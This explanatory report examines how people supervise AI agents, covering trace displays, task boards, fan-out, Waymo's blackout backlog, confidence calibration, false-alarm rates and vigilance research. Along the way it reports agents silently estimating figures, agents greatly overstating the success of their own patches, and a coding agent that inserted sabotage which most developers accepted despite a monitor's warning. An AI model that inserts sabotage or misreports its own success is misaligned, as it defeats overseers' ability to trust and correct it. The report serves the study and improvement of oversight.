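The first study was the closest to on-the-loop supervision because the agent was running. Participants gave it three tasks at the same time: put a pizza in an online cart, collect the tuna appetiser recipes, and work out what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could watch the browser, read the trace and take over. Among finished attempts, the person and agent together made errors in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

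The aquarium errors were small but had a large effect on the answer. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. Only two people caught that, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several had doubts about how the agent was working but didn't pursue them. One remarked that the agent wasn't using the official website, then added, "I'm just gonna trust it."

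In the second study, the researchers replaced the long trace with three kinds of summary, though the full version stayed available. Participants judged answers that the agent had already produced. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a "specification", a checklist of the task's requirements plus a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants took longest with the specification, at about nine minutes per task. Each design was tested on different tasks, so part of the gap may reflect easier questions. Participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, and it usually did, because the mistake was in how the agent carried out one step.

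The third study tested a redesigned display, which put the checklist and assumptions beside the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. Each of twelve new participants judged four finished answers with the redesign and four with the old display. Two answers in each set were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Participants who correctly caught an error took 271 seconds on average with the old display and 230 with the new one. Dividing the 41-second difference by the spread of about 62 seconds gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The published figure is −0.65 because times fell.

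| Measure | Old display | Redesign | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time when the participant caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Time over all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Share of judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when the participant missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Out of 48 judgements per display, participants got 37 right with the redesign and 35 with the old display. The study's averages imply that the whole gain came from no longer rejecting correct answers, which had happened twice with the old display. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the redesign did not help them catch more errors.

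The participants who missed errors were nevertheless more confident. A probable reason is the column of green ticks beside the requirements. The researchers made these annotations by hand, following the agent's own account of its work. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick, which looked to the supervisor like the result of a check.

A sample of twelve people is too small to estimate any of these effects precisely. The 95% interval for the accuracy effect runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display could do moderate harm or help a lot. The interval for the time saved in catching errors runs from about −1.5 to 0.1, so there may be no saving at all. The interval for the confidence effect, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero, and the estimate is based on 11 missed errors per display. The direction of this effect is worrying enough to deserve attention, but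 a larger study could easily find a smaller effect.

The second and third studies also used finished tasks. Participants could spend several minutes checking an answer that was no longer changing, and in the third study many redid the task in their own browser. Supervisors of a live agent have less time, and the work keeps changing as they check it, but they can see some mistakes as they happen. It is unknown whether that advantage outweighs the disadvantages.

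### ParallelPilot's task board

People who run several agents have the more basic difficulty of knowing which one to look at. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly did this, most with two to four sessions at once. They improvised ways to keep track, such as tiling terminal windows across extra monitors, keeping notes in text files and watching for a spinning icon to stop. They still came back to find that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

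ParallelPilot shows the sessions on one board with columns for done, running and next tasks. A running task has a blue card with a one-line summary and the files the agent has touched. If the agent stalls, hits an error or asks a question, the card turns yellow, blinks and shows a short explanation. A button opens the agent's terminal, where the programmer can answer. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green, but the task moves to "done" only after the programmer checks and confirms the result. The colours show only the agent's state, unlike confidence signals, which display an estimate of how likely the work is to be right.

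Before the agents start, the interface also reads the list of tasks, warns when two of them would change the same file, and proposes an order for them.

Sixteen developers each worked on two small software projects, a dating app and a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for one and ordinary Copilot for the other. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit. The bottom four rows of the table are ratings from 1 to 7.

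| Measure | Ordinary Copilot | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first four differences are statistically significant, and the last two aren't. In the intervention chain, the board greatly improved noticing, by the developers' own account, but did not detectably improve what they could do next. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest gain in control, but a large one seems unlikely, since control rose by less than half a point while noticing rose by more than two and a half.

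The interviews suggest this was because some developers knew the code less well than before. The board showed them when an agent needed input, but they had to know the code to decide what to tell it. Without ParallelPilot, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing every time they switched windows, which was tedious but kept them familiar with the work. One described the change as "giving up my internal representation". Another noticed that they tended to keep going forward and ask fewer follow-up questions. This is a mild form of the loss of situation awareness that aviation researchers have studied for decades.

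The study measured participants' output but not their oversight of the agents. They didn't have to review the code, and the researchers planted no errors for them to find. The study tested the planning tool, log and board together, so the extra tasks completed may be due more to better planning than to the board. Developers whose planning ratings rose most also tended to have the largest gains in tasks completed, whereas higher monitoring ratings were associated only with feeling more efficient.

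Commercial consoles face the same difficulty. Salesforce's live agent monitoring lets a customer-service manager follow conversations handled by the company's Agentforce agents. The manager's choice of which conversations to open matters a great deal, because a customer who thanks the agent for a wrong answer about a refund is harder to spot than one who demands a human. According to Wulf and colleagues, the same product also summarizes customers' queries for human staff and suggests replies that they can send with one click. A person who takes over a chat may therefore start from a model's account of it.

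### Fan-out

How many agents could one person supervise if the feed worked perfectly? Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich gave robotics a way to estimate this in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They called the number of robots one person can handle *fan-out*. It depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to set it going again:

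fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of its supervisor's time, each cycle lasts 15 minutes and the fan-out is 15 / 3 = 5. While the supervisor deals with one agent, the other four have enough work to last until their turn.

Interaction time includes finding the right window and remembering what the task was. If a better display cut it from three minutes to one and a half, fan-out would rise from five to nine. Fan-out also rises when a more capable agent works longer between questions. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that one person now runs twice as many agents, even if nobody has become better at spotting errors.

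Five is the best case, because it assumes that the agents take turns. In practice, an agent may need help while the supervisor is busy with another. Suppose both times vary randomly around the same averages of 12 and three minutes, following the exponential distributions common in queueing theory. With five agents, each request for help then waits 3.7 minutes on average. An average of one agent is waiting in the queue at any moment, even though the supervisor has nothing to do for a fifth of the day. If all five stop together, perhaps because a shared server has failed, the last one waits 12 minutes.

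Olsen and Goodrich's robots were mostly a problem when they stopped being useful, but an agent supervised on the loop can do damage while it stays busy, which the formula doesn't cover. The relevant neglect time is how long the supervisor dares to leave the agent alone, which may be much shorter than the time until its next question. If the supervisor in the example also spends one minute in every five checking each agent's work, each agent takes up 40% of their time, half for questions and half for checks, and the fan-out falls from five to two and a half. A supervisor who still follows five agents has probably stopped doing the checks.

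### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis are a large-scale example of one group of people supporting many machines. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but in uncertain situations a car can request advice from a remote assistance team. The car waits for the answer, so a human is in the loop for that decision, even though the car handles nearly everything else alone. The arrangement is economical as long as requests are rare and don't all arrive together.

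On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo confirmed that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send requests for confirmation before crossing. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and late answers added to the congestion. The company had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was small.

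Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Some signals were out as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

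Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car, by the regulator's definition, couldn't proceed without outside help. Not all of them can be attributed to the backlog. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, and that nobody can be sure help was necessary without reviewing each case. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the rest, and the company knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved. In its answer about the stoppages, Waymo doesn't state how many remote assistance staff were on duty or how long the cars waited, so the real fan-out can't be calculated.

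As an invented example of how such a system fails, suppose a car normally drives for 20 minutes between questions, and each question takes a helper half a minute to answer. Fan-out is 20.5 / 0.5 = 41, so one helper can just handle 40 cars. Now suppose a power cut leaves every car with a question after two minutes of driving. Fan-out drops to 2.5 / 0.5 = 5. The helper still answers two questions a minute, so each of the 40 cars gets an answer only once every 20 minutes. In that time it drives for two minutes, gets help for half a minute and stands still for 17.5. Keeping up would take eight helpers, and the seven extra helpers would have almost nothing to do on a normal day.

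The number of cars one person can supervise on ordinary days is a poor guide to staffing for a blackout, because the event that makes one car request help makes the others request it too. AI agents that share a model, a cloud provider or a login service have the same weakness, so a supervisor who comfortably follows ten of them may find that all ten need help at once.

A queue also treats each request separately, but stuck cars can block one another. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that this happened with some of the robotaxis. Clearing that kind of jam may require moving particular cars first, so someone has to see the whole street, which is hard for helpers who deal with each car as an independent case.

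Waiting for a human is probably the cautious choice for one driverless car at one dark traffic signal, but hundreds of cars waiting across a city without working signals obstruct traffic.

Waymo's remedies mostly reduce how often its cars ask for help. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they ask less. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dead signals, so that managers can react sooner than they did in December. The alert tracks the queue of questions, which a board of individual cars or agents can easily fail to show.

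Large groups of Waymo cars have become stuck since then for other reasons. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, some with flat batteries. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and that the company again suspended service. More remote helpers might have made little difference in either case, because they can't recharge a car or clear a flooded street by giving advice.

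## Confidence signals in green, amber and red

A supervisor with ten agents can't read ten status feeds, so a display may reduce each agent to a coloured light. People can take in a row of lights at a glance, but the same colour can stand for at least three things:

- the agent's operating state, such as running, waiting or stopped
- the estimated confidence in an output, meaning how likely it is to be right
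- the estimated risk of an action, meaning how likely it is to do harm and how much

Suppose an agent asked to free up disk space is about to delete a folder of old backups. Its state is green because it is running normally. Its confidence is also green because the command will almost certainly delete the folder. The risk is red because nobody has another copy. If the display shows only the state, a supervisor may take the green light to mean that the deletion is safe. The supervisor may also rush to an agent whose light is red only because it has stopped to ask a question, while an agent with a green light overwrites a customer's files.

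*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that even an accurate probability is of little use to someone who can't tell whether it refers to a fact, the risk of an action or the reliability of the agent's plan.

The word "confidence" is ambiguous. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight AI chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

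### How software makes a confidence colour

To show confidence as a colour, software first needs a score. There are four common ways to get one:

- **Model probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, and software can combine these into a score for the whole output. But the probabilities concern wording. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" compete with each other, though they give the same answer.
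- **Stated confidence.** The software asks the model for a number from 0 to 100. This is cheap and works with any model.
- **Agreement between samples.** The software runs the same question ten times, and if eight answers match, the score is 0.8. This costs ten times as much, and a model that makes the same mistake every time agrees with itself perfectly. It is also harder to apply to actions, because two different commands can have the same effect.
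- **A separate classifier.** A second model scores the work of the first. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains one that examines an agent's whole run instead of only its final answer. Auto mode's classifier also judges from outside, but its result is a decision to allow or block.

The software then compares the score with thresholds that somebody chose. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.6, a score of 0.93 is green, 0.75 is amber and 0.4 is red. A threshold can also trigger a handover to a person, as in the ServiceNow chatbot. *VeriOS* (2025) describes OS-Kairos, an agent that applies such a threshold to each action.

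Turning a score into a colour loses information. If green starts at 0.90, scores of 0.90 and 0.99 both appear green, although the first implies ten times as many errors. Scores of 0.89 and 0.90 get different colours despite being practically the same. The colours also mean little unless outputs with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a researcher sorts outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

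ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the total number of outputs and nₘ is the number in bin m. Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs, and the bins are the three colours:

| Colour | Outputs | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 70 | 95% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Amber | 20 | 70% | 65% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Red | 10 | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.010 |

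The ECE is 0.125, so confidence is off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Most of the error comes from the green outputs, which a supervisor is least likely to check. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, but confidence is too high for green and amber outputs and too low for red ones.

To be useful to a supervisor, a score must also rank correct outputs above wrong ones, which a low ECE doesn't guarantee. The agent in the example is right 74% of the time. If it gave every output a confidence score of 74%, its ECE would be zero, but every light would be amber. Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

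### Calibration of models answering questions

Language models tend to be overconfident, particularly on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, but accuracy was 79%. On easy science and reading questions, however, most of the models were underconfident.

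One of the six tests varied the difficulty of a single kind of question. Given a person's sex and current age, the models had to guess the age at which the person would die and state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Their confidence fell as the task got harder, but not by enough. In the hardest version, where the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34% and the true chance was about 10%.

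Larger recent models are better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.07, compared with 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A human tester still had the lowest error. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the kind of small, fast model a designer might choose for a live display, had an ECE of 0.34.

Even a capable model's confidence scores can be useless for setting colours if they are nearly all the same. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored almost all of its answers between 90 and 100. In a condition with buried evidence, the 118 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98%, but 81% were correct. A display that turned green at 90 or above would have shown green for about 22 wrong answers.

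A model's confidence seems more reliable as a ranking than as a probability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its forecasts for these had an AUROC of 0.71, which is useful for deciding what to try first but far from perfect. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents' scores helped with ranking but needed recalibrating against past results before they could be used as probabilities.

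### Calibration of agents

Agents' predictions of their own success can be much further off. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of each agent's model then inspected the finished patch, without running the tests, and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
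|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These models date from late 2025. A newer model that solves more of the tasks would have a smaller gap even if it made the same predictions, so the exact figures will soon be out of date.

When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the share of failed patches with a predicted success of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%, and the cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so it didn't help tell them apart. Simple recalibration worked better, cutting GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01. But with an AUROC of only 0.58, the corrected estimates are probably close to 35% for most patches, which makes them accurate on average but nearly useless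 for choosing which patch to check.

Scores for single steps can also mislead a supervisor about the whole run. If an agent takes 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The supervisor would see 20 green lights on a run that will probably fail. In practice, steps are rarely independent, and even when each step's score is perfectly calibrated, the chance that they all succeed depends on how the steps are related. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. The chance that both succeed is 25% if the steps are independent, 50% if both need the same coin to land heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

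Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step how likely they were to finish the task. In a simulated household, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B started out underconfident by about 12 percentage points. Among runs that reached the last ten of the 50 allowed steps, it was overconfident by 42 points. The stated confidence of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUROC of 0.29, so higher confidence tended to accompany failure. For both models, the number of steps taken, which a supervisor can track without asking the agent, predicted failure better than stated confidence did.

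Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall during most GPT and Claude runs, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' result. Successful household runs tended to finish early, so the runs that Lin and colleagues could still measure at late steps were mostly failures. Kaddour and colleagues measured every run at the same fractions of its length.

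*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search and similar tools made agents overconfident because they return noisy evidence. However, *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that revised prompts improved calibration in every model it tested. It seems sensible to measure calibration on the agent's actual work before assigning colours to its confidence, and again whenever the model or the prompt changes.

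### Why most flags are false alarms

Harmful actions are usually rare, and this makes even a good detector wrong most of the times it raises a flag. Suppose a group of agents takes 10,000 actions in a day, and 50 of them are harmful. The detector flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones:

- 0.90 × 50 = 45 harmful actions flagged
- 0.02 × 9,950 = 199 harmless actions flagged

That makes 244 flags, of which 45 (18%) are correct. Five harmful actions stay green. The vendor could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, although a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.5%.

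Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms increases missed harm, and vice versa. The middle row of the table shows the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same detector.

| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right | Harmful actions left green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 98% | 10% | 1,044 | 5% | 1 |
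| Middle | 90% | 2% | 244 | 18% | 5 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.2% | 50 | 60% | 20 |

Anthropic made the same trade when it added a second stage to auto mode's classifier.

A three-colour display uses two thresholds. If red starts at the strict threshold and amber at the middle one, there are 50 red actions, of which 30 are harmful, and 194 amber actions, of which 15 are harmful. Amber is hard to act on because only about one amber action in 13 is harmful, but a supervisor who ignores them all misses 15 of the 50 harmful actions.

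The table's figures hold only if the supervisor examines every flag properly, which is unlikely when four flags in five are false. A person who has investigated 30 false alarms in a morning will spend less time on the next one. Suppose the supervisor properly examines only 60% of the flags at the middle threshold, chosen roughly at random. They then catch 27 harmful actions. The detector flags fewer harmful actions at the strict threshold, but the supervisor would catch 30 by examining all 50 flags, so the strict threshold can prevent more harm.

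A dependable green light also reduces checking. At the middle threshold, about one green action in 1,950 is harmful, so a supervisor who spot-checks 20 a day would find a harmful one roughly every 98 days. Most people would reasonably stop checking long before that because they had found nothing harmful, and the five harmful actions would then go through unchecked.

As agents improve, a larger share of a detector's flags are false alarms. If only five actions in 10,000 are harmful, the same detector raises about 204 flags, of which four or five are correct. Its flags can therefore lose credibility even though the detector hasn't changed.

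People can also fail to act on a correct warning. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers working with a coding agent that inserted sabotage. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't paid much attention to the alerts.

### Do confidence displays improve people's reliance on AI?

A good confidence display should make people rely on an AI more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Experiments have found small, mixed effects.

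Warren and colleagues ran the largest of them, with 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mechanics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day, or a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high. Each screenshot showed a confidence label, a percentage, a prominent bubble, the sources, the sources with confident or cautious wording, or no indicator.

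Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. This difference of 0.15 is small, and about the same as the difference between their ratings of correct and incorrect answers. Once participants learned whether an answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust, but someone supervising an agent may never find out. Trust fell furthest when a wrong answer had been marked as high confidence.

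The experiment is a limited guide to supervision. Participants rated a screenshot but didn't have to act on it. Warren and colleagues also assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so participants couldn't have done better by heeding the indicator. The experiment shows how people react to a confidence signal, but not whether a well-calibrated one would help them.

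Other studies tested the effect on decisions more directly:

- *Engaging with AI* (2025) found the hoped-for pattern. When people saw the AI's confidence, they followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.
- *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low displayed confidence reduced trust and agreement in breast-cancer decisions and made diagnosis take longer. This is a benefit if the AI's advice is wrong and a cost if it is right.
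- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining the AI's uncertainty made no detectable difference to about 200 people's confidence in their decisions or to how much they said they relied on the AI. Their scores for reliance, on a scale from 10 to 50, averaged 33.4 with the explanation and 32.0 without any.

Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. In the trace experiment with Magentic-UI, people who missed an error were more confident when they saw a column of green ticks.

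People seem to respond at least a little to displayed confidence. Whether this helps probably depends on how well the score separates correct outputs from incorrect ones, and for agents it often does so poorly. None of these experiments tested green, amber and red lights on a running agent, where a supervisor would have seconds to decide and other agents to watch.

### What alarm management offers

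Refineries and power stations had too many alarms long before AI agents existed. In 1994, an explosion damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, according to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Computer control had made alarms almost free to add, so engineers had added thousands.

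The industry responded by treating the operator's attention as limited. A widely used guide from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, suggests an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, or 48 in an eight-hour shift. If the 10,000 actions in the example took place in one shift, the middle threshold would produce five times that many alarms. The strict threshold would come close to the suggested limit but leave 20 harmful actions marked green. No setting of this detector gives one supervisor both a manageable number of alarms and few misses. Whoever runs the agents would need a better detector, more supervisors or tighter limits on what the agents can do.

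Alarm engineers also insist that every alarm should call for a response from the operator. If there is nothing to do, the information belongs in a log. Many amber lights would fail this test, because "somewhat unsure" doesn't call for any particular action. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) similarly recommends that designers of AI products express confidence as a suggestion people can act on. In the aquarium task from the Magentic-UI study, "youth price estimated: check it" would have been more useful than "confidence 72%".

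Two other practices carry over easily to agents. Engineers rank alarms by the severity of the consequences and the time left to respond, and they keep the top rank rare. An irreversible deletion should therefore rank above a doubtful sentence in a draft, whatever their confidence scores. Engineers also group alarms that share a cause. If ten agents lose access to the same login service, the supervisor needs one alarm about the service instead of ten red lights.

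Colour alone is a poor signal for some supervisors. About one man in 12 and one woman in 200 have a colour-vision deficiency, which most often makes red and green hard to distinguish. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, therefore require that colour not be the only way to convey information. A road traffic light also uses position, with red at the top, but a single dot that changes colour lacks that cue. Adding a shape and a word fixes this. A word such as "waiting", "unsure" or "irreversible" also tells all supervisors whether the light concerns state, confidence or risk.

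### Flags that call in a human at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment in which flags brought a person into real customer-service work. The experiment took place in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, and covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba gave 302 workers an AI agent that could handle standard requests by itself, while the other 345 continued to answer every chat themselves.

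Only about 6% of chats were simple enough for the agent. The worker assigned to such a chat could watch it on a dedicated screen and take over at any time, so the worker was on the loop. Workers had about three chats open at once, including ones they handled alone, so Alibaba also ran two monitoring algorithms. One checked for signs of frustration in the customer's language, and the other for requests that had moved beyond what the agent could do. When either detected a high risk of failure, it transferred the chat to the worker, who had to finish it.

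In the randomised comparison, the chats that the agent was allowed to handle became about 15% shorter, but their satisfaction ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within a week with the same issue didn't clearly change in the main analysis, though it rose by 2.5 percentage points when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by the hour. Ratings for the workers' other chats rose slightly, by 0.09. These workers switched away from the harder chats less often, apparently because the agent had taken some of the routine work.

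Wang and colleagues then sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by whether and how they reached a person. They matched each chat with a similar one that a worker handled without the agent, using details such as the type of issue and the tone of the customer's first message.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged a request beyond the agent's ability | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
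| Algorithm flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over before any flag | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The lengths in the table are percentages converted from the paper's coefficients, which come from a model of the logarithm of length. The paper treats the coefficients themselves as percentages, so it reports the 48% reduction in the last row as 64.6%.

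Flags about the agent's ability worked well. Workers took longer than they would have with a fresh chat, but customers were as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start. Flags about frustration tended to come late in the chat, after the customer was already annoyed. Workers who took over these chats sent about nine messages instead of ten and were less likely to offer explanations or follow-up unprompted. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when a chat looks beyond saving. Pay may have contributed, because Alibaba paid workers by volume for these simple chats but by both volume and quality for harder ones.

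The algorithms that flagged the agent's chats missed some dissatisfied customers, so a green light doesn't guarantee that a chat is going well. Relative to similar chats with a person, customers rated the agent's unflagged chats almost as poorly as those flagged for frustration. Since these customers were no more likely to come back, Wang and colleagues think they disliked the agent's manner more than its solutions. Only about one chat in six received a rating, so the customers who rated may not be typical.

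Wang and colleagues' conclusion that early intervention makes the difference is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Alibaba randomly assigned the agent to workers, but it did not randomly assign flags to chats. A chat flagged for frustration has, by definition, gone badly, whereas its matched comparison only started out similarly and may have gone well. Some of the 0.93 fall would therefore appear even if the worker had handled the takeover perfectly. Workers also chose which chats to take over early, and they may have chosen the ones they could save.

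The experiment can't show how many of the flags were false alarms either. The algorithms transferred more than half of the agent's chats to a person, and after a transfer nobody could tell whether the agent would have managed alone. To find out, Alibaba would have had to leave a random sample of flagged chats with the agent. It could also have tested a different frustration threshold, so that some workers received chats flagged for frustration a few messages earlier but were interrupted more often.

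## Why people miss failures while watching a reliable system

Alibaba's workers had two algorithms to alert them when a chat went wrong. A supervisor without a dependable alarm has to catch failures by watching, and people are bad at this for at least four reasons. Their attention declines during a long watch, and they miss rare events more often than common ones. They also check a system less when it behaves consistently, and they understand a task less well once they stop doing it themselves.

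These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For instance, a break can restore a supervisor's attention, but the supervisor will still need to find out what the agent did in the meantime.

### Attention declines within half an hour

During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer they watched, the more signals they missed, despite long training and an obvious reason to care. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

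Mackworth published the clock test in 1948. As Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a pointer moved around a plain white dial in equal steps, one per second. Participants had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of its movements. Some participants watched for one or two hours without a break, and others for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

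Detection dropped after the first half-hour and stayed low, but a break restored it completely. Some participants also had to listen for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply. Others had a second display that showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone. They were warned to expect more signals while it was there, but the warning made no difference to their detection.

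The decline in detection during a watch is reliable but not enormous. The National Academies put it at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower fall after that. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three laboratories in which observers detected between about 67% and 85% of signals at the start and 10 to 20 percentage points fewer at the end. Most of the misses at the end of a watch were therefore of a kind that fresh observers also made.

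Researchers still disagree about what declines over a long watch. Supervisors might become less able to tell a dangerous command from a harmless one, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. They might still see the difference but want more evidence before objecting, which is a shift in criterion. Or they might stop paying attention for a while. The National Academies attributed the decline in many experiments to a shift in criterion, and limited true losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks. *The vigilance decrement* adds that lapses in attention produce results that are hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. The remedy depends on the cause, because an alarm sound helps someone who has looked away, while someone who has become reluctant to object may need to hear about the failures they let pass.

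People get worse at detecting signals as harmless events come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same, so a rapidly scrolling status feed is a poor way to catch failures. The evidence on watching several displays is contradictory. In one experiment with three displays, detection declined from the first signal. In others, with 6 to 36 sources, detection declined little or not at all over several hours, though observers missed many signals throughout. It is therefore unclear whether a supervisor's detection declines faster when following ten agents than when following one.

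### Rare failures are easier to miss

Mackworth's signals were brief, so a momentary lapse was enough to miss one. Radiologists and baggage screeners, by contrast, can examine an image for as long as they like. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether rarity causes misses even without a time limit. Their untrained participants looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage.

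*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a fourfold increase in the rate at which participants missed tools as the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives the lower share as 2% and reports that false alarms fell as misses rose. Participants had become more willing to answer that no tool was there.

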